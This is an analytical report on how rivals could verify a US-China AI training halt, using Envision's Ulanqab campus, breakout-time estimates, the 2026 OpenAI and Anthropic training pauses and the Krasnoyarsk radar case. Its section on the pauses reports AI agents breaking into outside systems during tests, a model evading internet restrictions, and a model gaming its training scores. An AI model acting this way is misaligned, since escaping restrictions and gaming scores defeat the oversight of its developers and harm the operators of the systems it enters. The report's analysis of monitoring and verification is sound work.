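Al Jazeera's open-source unit, which investigates using satellite images and other public material, traced the construction. According to Lebanon24's account of its findings, the site was farmland and a small village in July 2025 and had enormous buildings about 15 months later. Envision handed over the first phase, with about 200 MW of capacity, to customers in late October 2026. The second phase is due in the second quarter of 2027.

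Envision (2026) had already announced the commissioning of the campus on 6 August, so some halls may have been running before the handover. The company plans to expand the campus to more than 2 GW. The main building covers 120,000 square metres, and Envision says it could eventually hold a million AI accelerators (chips that speed up AI work).

SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-center research firm, gives smaller figures. Its 7 November account describes an 800 MW campus with 120 MW built within a year. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* adds that SemiAnalysis's researchers visited in September and that the 800 MW is IT power due by the end of 2027. It also reports that Envision is building the campus in four phases for two unnamed internet companies. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* also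 puts the first phase at 120 MW.

If the 120 MW is IT power too, adding Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead would bring the whole site to 168 MW. That would explain only part of the gap. Envision may also have finished more halls between the visit and the handover.

The figure of a million accelerators is even harder to interpret. Envision expects them to deliver a million petaflops, or 10²¹ operations a second, but Xataka's *China ha levantado el mayor edificio del mundo para centros de datos* points out that the company hasn't said at what numerical precision. Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones, so the full building might match a million H100s or only half a million. As of August, Envision also hadn't disclosed which chips it would use, how many it had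 installed or when the building would be full.

The power supply is easier to check. Envision has 420 MW of wind farms for the campus, and Tom's Hardware reports that turbines around Ulanqab produce about 35% to 40% of their maximum output on average. That is an average of 147 to 168 MW, or 61% to 70% of the 240 MW expected for the first two phases. Batteries that can supply power for four hours cover short lulls in the wind and could smooth the swings in a training run's power use.

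Wind turbines are easy to count in satellite images. To get the same share of a 2 GW load from wind, Envision would need about 3,500 MW of turbines, more than eight times the current capacity. Without them, the campus would have to stay smaller than planned or take more power from the grid, which would probably require new transmission lines.

If the United States and China had agreed to a training halt in July 2025 and the campus had gone up exactly as it did, American analysts could have followed every stage of construction but would have had little reason to single it out. Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* reports that nearly 30,000 workers were building 22 computing projects in the same development zone. CNN reporters who visited put the number of data centers planned for the city at almost 90, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască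 cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. During such a boom, China would be nearly as likely to build Galaxy if it were keeping the halt as if it were breaking it, so the likelihood ratio would be close to one.

Construction also lags behind the decision to build. Envision must have chosen the site and ordered equipment before construction replaced the fields. A campus that opens in the first year of a halt therefore mostly reflects plans made before the halt. Stopping work halfway would also be expensive, even for an owner who meant to comply.

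### Four explanations for one campus

Envision's publicity suggests that the building is meant for inference. The company advertises the building's capacity to generate tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It also told Global Times that the city offers minimal delay for online computing tasks (*Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026). Delay matters to someone waiting for a chatbot's answer, but a training run doesn't need to be near users.

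This is weak evidence, however. A company planning to train in secret could also advertise tokens, and the chips that generate attempts in reinforcement learning do produce tokens. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, a Xinhua article published by Global Times, puts the network delay to Beijing at under five milliseconds and recommends the location for both training and inference. VNET, another company with a campus in Ulanqab, openly says that its site handles training-related requests, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. DeepSeek, which develops its own models, reportedly plans a gigawatt of capacity in the city.

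Galaxy's tenants might also use it for general cloud work, such as storing videos, running online shops or renting computers to other companies. They are unlikely to fill it with ordinary servers alone, since Envision built the campus around AI chips, but a mixture is plausible. Galaxy's liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, so one hall could presumably hold both kinds.

A third possibility is reserve capacity, meaning buildings, power or chips kept ready for later use. A company might build it for ordinary commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that Envision built the first phase for about a fifth of what a comparable American project would cost, so it could afford to put up halls before it had chips or customers to fill them. But a government might also encourage such building so that it could train quickly if the halt collapsed or if it decided to break the halt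 itself, and the halls would look the same in every case.

In the guilty explanation, one of the tenants, or the state acting through a tenant, is already training a model beyond the limit. The table shows what would help an observer decide between each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Most useful observation | What could mislead the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Inference or general cloud | Cooling capacity per square metre of hall | Cloud companies also rent out AI chips |
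| Inference or reserve | Working fans, water vapour and heat | Cold air reduces the need for cooling |
| General cloud or reserve | Electricity use over several months | A cloud business with few customers uses little power |
| Inference or forbidden training | Audited records of tokens served, compared with the electricity used | The owner keeps the records |
| General cloud or forbidden training | Tenants' contracts, and network traffic that shows whether one job occupies many halls | A tenant may be a front for someone else |
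| Reserve or forbidden training | A rise from very little load to sustained full load | A large new customer has the same effect |

Satellites can help a rival check a campus's cooling equipment, fans and heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* notes that two of the three zones at Huawei's campus in Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, later received enough cooling for AI chips and the third did not. But to distinguish forbidden training from a busy lawful service, the rival needs records, access to the internal network or a witness. For example, if the tenants' records accounted for only half of the chips' work, inspectors could ask about the other half.

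Even with full access, inspectors couldn't settle every question about reserve capacity. An unused hall held for next year's customers contains the same equipment as one held for training that would break the halt next year. Only the owner's plans distinguish them, and the owner may not have decided yet.

### Finished buildings with few working chips

Much of Ulanqab's capacity is evidently not in use. Local authorities told Global Times in October 2026 that the development zone had 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000, or 64%, were operating. CBS News reporters who visited in November could see many racks from the road that still had no servers. Reported occupancy in the Horinger area is about 76%.

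Installed chips can also sit idle. From 2022, the Chinese government encouraged server farms in remote, energy-rich provinces, but local demand was low and much of the hardware went unused, according to Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, which relays a 2025 Financial Times report. Officials planned to link these sites with Huawei's networking technology and sell the surplus capacity. New data centers near large cities would focus on inference, with Ulanqab serving Beijing and Tianjin, while the older remote sites would switch to training. The plan had good commercial reasons, but during a halt a rival could easily see a plan to move idle chips into training as preparation for a breach.

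Idle chips are much closer to being used for training than empty racks are, because their owner could start using them within days. For empty racks, someone still has to obtain, deliver and install the chips.

The gap between a finished shell and a working data center can also be long. Building 4 at Horinger was structurally complete, apart from some cooling towers, in February 2025. In March 2026 the towers were in place, but Epoch AI saw no water vapour above them, while vapour was rising from Building 1. By May cars were parked outside, and coloured streaks in the satellite images showed that the fans were spinning. The satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving blades leave streaks. Epoch AI did not count the building as operational until then, 15 months after the shell was nearly finished.

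The missing towers caused some of that delay, so waiting for chips doesn't explain all of it. Still, the delay is a reason for caution about the dates for VNET's campus. Epoch AI assumes that each building there starts operating three months after structural completion, which would be too early if the chips arrived late.

Signs that equipment is idle can also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* records that some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus had snow in their fan openings in December 2025. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off. But they could have been spares, or the campus may have needed fewer chillers in the cold. Ulanqab's climate cools servers naturally for nearly ten months a year, and Galaxy has no central chiller plant. A lack of visible activity on the roof there would therefore be weak evidence of how many chips were running.

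The authorities put Ulanqab's total computing capacity at 190,000 petaflops, which gives a rough check on Galaxy. If they mean 16-bit operations, that equals about 190,000 H100s, and Epoch AI attributes 123,000 of them to VNET's campus. Galaxy's tenants would have to share the remaining 67,000 with Alibaba, Huawei and the city's other users. On these figures, Galaxy's first phase must hold far fewer than the 200,000 H100-equivalents that 200 MW might support.

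The check could be wrong, because the official total may predate the October handover or use a different numerical precision, and Epoch AI's figure for VNET is an estimate. But like the rack counts, it suggests that buildings and power have been added faster than chips.

The most likely cause is China's shortage of advanced chips, which US export restrictions have worsened. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, reporting on Epoch AI's study of Horinger, concludes that China is limited by chips rather than electricity. It also cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese data center would do 40% as much computation as a leading American one with the same power. Henry Wang, who heads a Chinese think tank, told CBS News that electricity may become the bottleneck, and that China has the advantage in electricity.

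The shortage may not last. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of dies, the pieces of silicon inside Huawei's Ascend chips. A die still needs memory and packaging before it can be used, and the empty racks of 2026 suggest that production hadn't caught up by then. If it does, a half-empty campus could fill with chips within a year or so, without new construction. A rival that had dismissed Galaxy as empty would get no warning from its satellite images unless they happened to show the deliveries.

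### Breakout time and the Iran deal

Diplomats have faced a similar problem with uranium. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can go on to enrich it for a bomb, and Iran always said that its program was peaceful. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was designed to work whether or not this was true. It limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one weapon if it decided to. This interval, called breakout time, gave the other governments time to notice and respond.

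A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before the Trump–Xi summit, applies the same idea to AI. Governments would set the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means a system that can improve itself without human help, or one that enables biological attacks on people.

Governments could lengthen this interval by deleting the weights of the strongest existing models, so that a cheater would have to start further back, or by reducing the number of chips any one organisation may hold, so that a cheater would advance more slowly. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, governments would tighten the limits again.

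This interval is longer than one forbidden training run takes, because a run just over the limit might produce a harmless model, and the cheater might then need more runs, experiments and data.

The most serious objection to the comparison with Iran is that nobody knows how to estimate the two or three years. Engineers can calculate how much work it takes to enrich a kilogram of uranium, but progress in AI is much less predictable, and better models can speed up work on their successors. The proposal therefore allows a wide margin, on the grounds that it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months. This is sensible if the error is about threefold, but the proposal gives no reason to rule out a tenfold error. It also assumes that, at the current pace, AI was only one or two years from improving itself, so a target of two or three years would require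 governments to roll back existing models from the start.

Iran also had no bomb in 2015, while the United States and China already have advanced models and many chips. According to the proposal, however, new chips are easier to control than new centrifuges. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it builds only about 60 a year. Controlling these machines would help limit future supply, but it would not affect chips already in data centers, and SMIC has produced Huawei's chips without those machines.

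Critics could add that the Iran deal failed, since the United States left it in 2018. The proposal attributes the failure to politics rather than the deal's design, which is fair. But the deal provided a year of warning only while its limits on capacity held. After the US withdrawal, Iran expanded its enrichment, and its breakout time eventually shrank to weeks.

Inspections are a further difference. International inspectors had regular access to Iran's enrichment plants, so they could expect to notice a change soon after it began. The useful quantity is

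warning time = breakout time − time taken to notice

A breakout time of a year is little help under a halt that relies on satellites, because they can't show a switch from inference to training, so the other side may not find out that the year has started.

### A forbidden run at Ulanqab

The length of a training run depends on the capacity of the campus. Suppose that all 200 MW of Galaxy's first phase can go to chips, that each H100-equivalent needs one kilowatt, and that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. The campus would then have 200,000 H100-equivalents, which together would deliver 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 72 days. With 2 GW, the same run would take about seven days.

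One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is probably too optimistic for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.8 kilowatts at VNET's campus in Ulanqab and 2.1 at Huawei's in Horinger, both of which it thinks use Huawei chips. At two kilowatts, which is close to these estimates, the times double to about 145 and 14 days.

Some chips would do much worse. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the campus has 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5.3 kilowatts each. Epoch AI believes it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. This table gives the number of days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for each published size of the Galaxy campus, treating all the power as available to the chips:

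| Power per H100-equivalent | 120 MW | 200 MW | 800 MW | 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 121 days | 72 days | 18 days | 7 days |
| 2 kW | 241 days | 145 days | 36 days | 14 days |
| 5.3 kW | 639 days | 383 days | 96 days | 38 days |

The type of chip therefore matters about as much as the size of the campus, and an outsider can easily get it wrong. Epoch AI's December 2025 entry for Zhangbei in its satellite explorer gives 66,000 H100-equivalents on 85 MW, twice the computing power on half the electricity, presumably because Epoch AI assumed different chips. A rival that used this older ratio of computing power to electricity would have expected a forbidden run there to finish about four times as fast.

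All these times assume that the chips are already installed. For a building that is partly empty,

breakout time = time to obtain and install the chips + time to complete the run

The cheater could secretly prepare the data and software elsewhere beforehand. If it had also stored the chips in a warehouse, and installing them took the three months that Epoch AI allows, a 200 MW site with the less efficient chips would need nearly eight months to install them and finish the training run. A 2 GW campus would need at least three and a half months, including only two weeks for the run.

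If the chips aren't in a warehouse, the breakout time could be much longer. Filling 2 GW of capacity would take a million H100-equivalents at two kilowatts each, more than twelve times as many as Epoch AI thinks Huawei has at Horinger. The breakout time for the finished Galaxy campus would therefore depend largely on the supply of chips.

By the same arithmetic, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a year on about 40,000 H100-equivalents, so a one-year margin would require a state to have no more than that available. These would need 40 MW at one kilowatt each, or 80 MW at two, and Galaxy's first phase is larger than either on any of the published figures. A full 2 GW campus at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent would leave a year's margin only if the forbidden run needed about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 50 times as much.

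### Lawful capacity as a kind of stockpile

If Envision had built Galaxy during a halt, the Chinese government could say that the halt restricted training and that the campus was for companies with users to serve. The US government could reply that the campus had made a forbidden training run possible within a few months. Both statements would be true, and better satellite images wouldn't settle the disagreement over which one should count.

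The American reply is right about breakout time. Chips shorten it whatever their owner bought them for, just as Iran's centrifuges did. The weights of a strong permitted model also shorten it, as partly enriched uranium does, because some of the cheater's work is already done. An owner that already has the chips can decide to train on them in a day, without spending more than a year building a campus. Even a sincere promise to use the chips only for inference doesn't bind a later government that inherits them.

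However, chips that are serving customers are less readily available than stored uranium. If the Chinese government took over all of Galaxy for training, the tenants' services would slow down or stop, and millions of users might notice. Outsiders could watch for this without access to the site. Taking a fifth of the chips would cause much less disruption, but the run would last about a year, assuming one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

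The owner of idle chips can switch them to training without disrupting users who might complain. Reserve capacity therefore allows a faster and less noticeable breakout than a busy service of the same size, and a rival has good reason to worry about it more. The owner could try to disguise the reserve by running unimportant inference work that it could drop at any moment. Electricity records wouldn't expose this, but records of paying customers might.

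The same reasoning applies even more strongly to American data centers. According to Xataka, Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. That would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the same run in about 13 days. If the United States objected to Galaxy because of its breakout time, China could object to Colossus 2 for the same reason, and a capacity limit that satisfied both countries would also have to apply to American companies.

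A halt that restricts only training would let both sides keep building data centers and filling them with chips. If Envision opens a second 120 MW phase in 2027 and its tenants fill it with similar chips, a forbidden training run at Galaxy would take half as long as before.

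## The company training pauses of 2026, with construction still under way

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each paused part of its training while construction of data centers continued across the United States. The pauses are a weak test of whether construction rises and falls with training, because they lasted only weeks and both companies planned to resume.

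### What stopped, and for how long

Each pause followed an incident in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, went where they weren't supposed to on a network. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. In September, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

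Most details in the table come from three company posts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The last row relies on press reports that quote OpenAI.

| What stopped | When | What stayed paused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | For two weeks, following the Hugging Face incident | Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems |
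| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | For several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Some high-risk environments |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use" for its most capable models | From 20 or 25 September to 1 October | The run that had got around the restrictions, which OpenAI said it would not resume |

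An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which the model attempts them. Anthropic therefore suspended certain kinds of practice rather than training as a whole. Its remark that "the majority of RL has resumed" (RL is reinforcement learning) suggests the suspension was fairly broad, but Anthropic didn't say in the post what share of training had stopped.

The September pause sounds like the broadest, and its limits are the hardest to determine. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the pause's scope, but it is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference. Training a base model on text needs no tools, so if the phrase covers training, OpenAI could have continued training base models throughout the pause. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned only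 reinforcement learning and internal inference, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

The length of the pause is also uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 11 days must be counted from 20 September, when the incident occurred and OpenAI stopped the one run involved. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on Friday 25 September to stop the rest, so the wider pause may have lasted only six days.

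None of this amounts to a training halt as rival governments would understand it. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary written in early September, likewise points out that neither company was fully pausing over the summer, and that the campaign group PauseAI would want a far broader and longer pause.

Even a short pause can prevent a lot of computation, however. OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A two-week training pause on 100,000 H100s that would otherwise run at 40% of peak speed would prevent about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of computation, half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The figure would be higher for newer chips.

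### What outsiders could have noticed

If those 100,000 chips had gone idle, the site's load would have fallen by roughly 120 MW, based on the earlier figure of 1.2 kilowatts per H100. The local utility would have seen the drop on its meters. SatVu's thermal satellite HotSat-2, which was in commercial service by then, might also have detected it.

A company that pauses one training run can keep using its chips for other work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. Its new monitoring system, which checks what models do during training, uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Before the October restart, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. OpenAI's post on the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, calls this "high-compute red-teaming", meaning simulated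 attacks that use a lot of computing power.

So the load may hardly have changed. The three company posts used for the table include no electricity figures and don't list the sites where the paused work was running. An outsider would need both to compare a site's load before, during and after a pause.

Training pauses with known dates are rare, so it would be worth comparing these dates with electricity use. The utility that supplies one of OpenAI's training sites could publish hourly load from July to October, and OpenAI could say when it stopped and restarted each large run there. If load clearly dropped during the pauses, that would show that load monitoring can catch at least some of them. If load stayed flat, that would show that a company can stop its most important training without a visible change in electricity use, and by the same reasoning could restart it undetected.

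A developer can also use electricity for training that it later discards, as Anthropic did in February. Its staff saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its scores, so they threw away three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier copy of the weights. Electricity readings for those three days would have been the same if Anthropic had kept the results. A halt with a FLOP limit would need a rule on whether discarded training counts.

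Brief interruptions will probably become more common as well. OpenAI's new procedures require staff to pause a run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). An afternoon's drop in a site's electricity load would then have one more innocent explanation.

New products are no better a guide to current training. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and Anthropic released a model called Fable 5.1 at about the same time. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before its release and had spent the last few weeks being cleared for it. A rival that saw a new model released during a halt could easily mistake it for evidence of current training.

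Outsiders learned about the pauses late, from the companies themselves. On 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause that had apparently already ended. It restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, anyone relying on the company's September statement would have thought training was still paused. In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete about three-quarters of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

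OpenAI had no duty to report the restart sooner. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed from pacing across the whole field, which it thinks should be "legible and verifiable". The summer pauses were companies' own decisions, and neither company's August post mentions an outside check that the paused work had stopped. The closest thing to independent scrutiny was a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

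An inspector of a real halt would have to check many separate jobs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went through its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The pause therefore applied to some jobs on some machines while others kept running. In the September incident, the run did not shut down automatically as expected, and even OpenAI's staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

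### Construction in the same months

Cleanview (2026), a company that sells data on data centers, counts how many are under construction in the United States. Each month, its analysts check new satellite images of campuses and record when work on the foundations and steel begins; they don't count land clearing.

| Period in 2026 | Capacity on which construction started | Buildings | Average size |
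|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 11.7 GW | 96 | 122 MW |
| July to September | 8.4 GW | 65 | 129 MW |
| October | 4.6 GW | not given | |

The company pauses all happened in or around the third quarter of 2026. Data-center construction starts that quarter were 28% below the record set in the spring, but still the third-highest on record and 55% above the same quarter of 2025. When Cleanview published the figures in November, the country had 58 GW of data centers under construction and 65 GW operating.

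An observer who treated new construction as a sign of training would have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of faking their pauses. The strongest apparent evidence would have come in October, when builders started a 720 MW building in West Virginia for Anthropic and a 461 MW building in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. Anthropic had said in a post on 31 August that some of its training environments were still paused.

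As far as the companies' accounts show, the accusation would have been wrong. Cleanview estimates that a data center opening today reflects a decision made about two years ago. A building started in August 2026 may not run its first chip until 2028. A company that stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks has no reason to cancel such a building, particularly when the projects developers started this year will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. The observer would have seen nearly the same amount of construction with or without the pauses, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

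The pauses of 2026 were far too short to show how construction would respond to a halt that companies expected to last for years. Companies might order fewer buildings, because they would need less capacity for training, or they might order just as many and use them for inference.

### The dip that looked like restraint

The same figures also fit the opposite reading, that construction slowed with the pauses, suspiciously well. Construction starts fell in the quarter of the pauses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and October became the second-biggest month for construction starts on record. On the Stargate campus in Michigan, builders started the first building in May, the second in June and the third in October, with none in the three months when the companies were pausing. A rival hoping to see American restraint could have found this pattern persuasive.

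The slowdown's timing is almost certainly a coincidence. Developers also build for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, and the delay between deciding to build and starting construction is too long for a pause in August to have had an effect so soon. Cleanview says it is too early to call the slowdown a trend. If November and December match October, the fourth quarter will set a record of about 14 GW.

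A few very large projects can shift the totals considerably. The West Virginia and Michigan buildings and a 450 MW one in Abilene for Microsoft made up more than a third of October's capacity. According to a comment beneath Cleanview's analysis, the third-quarter fall would have been 14% rather than 28% if all three had started a month earlier. But the number of buildings fell by about a third, according to the same comment, while their average size barely changed. So the dip was probably real, though its exact size depends on when a few projects started.

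Its cause is uncertain. Builders may have been waiting for permits, grid connections or gas turbines, or facing local opposition. A second comment on the same page supports this kind of explanation over falling demand. It puts Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity at $390 billion at the end of October, up from $279 billion three months earlier. If those figures are right, the main supplier of AI chips wasn't expecting a slowdown. But the commitments cover several years and the whole world, so they are weak evidence about one American quarter.

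Cleanview's count also warrants some caution, since the company sells the underlying data and its analysis gives no margin of error. Judging by Ajman, the start dates are probably fairly reliable. But construction starts long before the cooling equipment arrives, so the gigawatt figures must depend partly on what developers have announced. The totals also include all kinds of data centers, some of which will never hold AI chips. An independent count using the same definition of a start would help, especially for a change as modest as 28%.

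For a rival, the 58 GW already under construction probably matters more than any one quarter's rise or fall. If the United States banned new starts on the day it signed a halt but let builders finish what they had begun, American capacity would still grow from 65 GW to 123 GW over the next few years, assuming nothing closed. In satellite images, the country would appear to be in a building boom even if it were keeping to both the halt and the ban.

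### Connection requests and state limits

Requests to connect to the grid are an even less reliable sign than construction, though developers usually have to file them before building starts. In Texas alone, companies have asked to connect about 474 GW of new load, mostly for data centers. That is eight times the capacity under construction in the whole country. Developers started building 38 GW nationwide in the past 12 months, and at that pace they would need more than 12 years to build everything in the Texas queue.

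Much of the requested capacity will probably never be built. A developer can ask for power at several sites and build at only one, or ask before it has a customer. Cleanview says other early signs have similar problems, since companies announce far more than they build and permits show only what a developer plans. A rival that added up requests would greatly overestimate future training capacity. It would also learn little from a sudden fall in requests, which might mean only that the state had made speculative ones more expensive.

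Texas also shows how a government can interrupt this evidence for reasons unrelated to training. The governor paused approvals in August 2026, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold as the company strengthened the security of its own systems. A rival might mistake the overlapping pauses for a common policy, although a state's pause on approvals does not stop training in data centers that already have power.

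After the November elections, nine other states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or already imposed a pause on data centers. Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity. Most of the pledges affect projects that haven't broken ground, so construction starts should be among the first figures to show an effect, perhaps in 2027, and operating capacity would show it later.

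A Chinese analyst might then see American construction fall for several quarters and conclude that Washington was holding back, even though the federal government has taken the opposite position. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". State limits could still slow the growth of computing power by making land and grid connections scarcer, which would matter to a rival worried about breakout time.

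Construction could also recover without any change in training, because developers can move projects to states that still accept them and a new governor can lift a pause. If construction jumped for either reason during a halt, a rival that had attributed the earlier fall to restraint might mistake the recovery for a breach.

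## Cold War precedents: a radar, a power grid and underground tests

Rivals are more likely to misread each other's construction if they never agreed which buildings would count as a breach. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement about large radars, and the Soviet Union then built one in a location it prohibited.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October. Each side promised not to defend its whole territory against nuclear missiles, because a country with such a defence might feel safe enough to attack first.

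Large radars were difficult to regulate because they can warn of an attack, track satellites or guide interceptors that shoot missiles down. The negotiators wanted to allow warning but not a nationwide defence. Article VI therefore permits new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and "oriented outward". A radar there can see missiles coming but doesn't help much to defend the interior, according to a commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

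An agreed statement attached to the treaty, which FAS also reproduces, adds a limit on size. It applies to phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, and it uses a measure called potential:

potential = average power emitted (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential (mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters) above three million. The exceptions were radars the treaty specifically allowed and those used to track objects in space or monitor the other side's compliance.

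In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a series of new early-warning radars, including one at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Radars of this type had a transmitting antenna of 30 by 40 metres. A radar with an antenna that large would reach the limit at an average power of only 2.5 kilowatts, so an observer who could measure the antenna hardly needed to know the power.

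An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, several years into its construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. It stood ten stories high. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that the radar was more than 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and that its antenna faced across about 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. Analysts could establish from photographs that both the location and the orientation were wrong. By April 1987 a Swedish company was selling a satellite image that appeared to confirm the American claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

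The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty did not restrict where space-tracking radars could be built, so the radar would have been legal if that was its purpose.

### A permitted purpose in a forbidden place

Some American officials and senators believed that the radar would direct a missile defence, but the CIA apparently didn't. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) describes a classified 1984 CIA report that concluded that the radar pointed the wrong way to track incoming American land-based missiles. The radar also used a frequency that nuclear explosions would disrupt, and it had only one face, whereas the Soviet Union's missile-defence radars had four.

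Intelligence officials told Kaplan that the Krasnoyarsk radar was most likely an early-warning radar, meant to cover the northern Pacific, where American submarines had begun to carry a new missile. They thought the builders had chosen an inland site because a radar nearer the coast would have stood on frozen tundra, where maintenance is very hard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* also judged that its orientation was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet warning coverage but not very useful for tracking satellites. According to Podvig's history, the radar was the same type as the Soviet early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. He thinks it should have counted as an early-warning radar, although it would certainly have tracked satellites too.

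So the radar probably had a purpose that the treaty allowed, but its location and orientation still made it a violation. If the treaty had banned only radars *intended* for missile defence, the US government would have had to prove an intention that its own intelligence agency doubted.

The exception for space tracking made the radar's purpose matter again. A commentary published by FAS in March 1984 argued that the dispute came down to "the interpretation of intent". This is true of the exception, the only part of the agreement the Soviet government could use in its defence. Its own experts seem to have found the defence weak. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country.

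### Why construction was enough

The Soviet Union broke the treaty before the radar was finished, and the radar never went into operation. A staff paper attached to Colin Powell's July 1988 memo to Ronald Reagan, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, explains why this mattered. Large radars take years to build, so if neither side had any in forbidden places, each could expect years of warning before the other had a nationwide defence. According to the paper, the government's legal and policy experts all agreed that this was why the ban was essential to the treaty. Most also thought the work already done at Krasnoyarsk had used up some of the warning time.

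The treaty's text is a little less clear. Article II expressly counts missile-defence radars that are still under construction, whereas the rule on early-warning radars only forbids either side to "deploy" them in the wrong place. A lawyer could have argued that an unfinished radar isn't deployed. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, didn't make that argument when he finally admitted that the construction had violated the treaty.

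In August 1988 a Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, suggested fitting baffles that would restrict the radar's beam to space tracking and letting American inspectors confirm it. He later proposed running the station jointly. The baffles and inspections would have settled the question of the radar's purpose, but the US government refused because it also cared about warning time. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, it answered that such a solution wouldn't restore the "lead time protection" that the treaty had provided. The Soviets could presumably have removed the baffles much faster than they could have built a new radar. A promise to use a finished data center only for inference has the same weakness.

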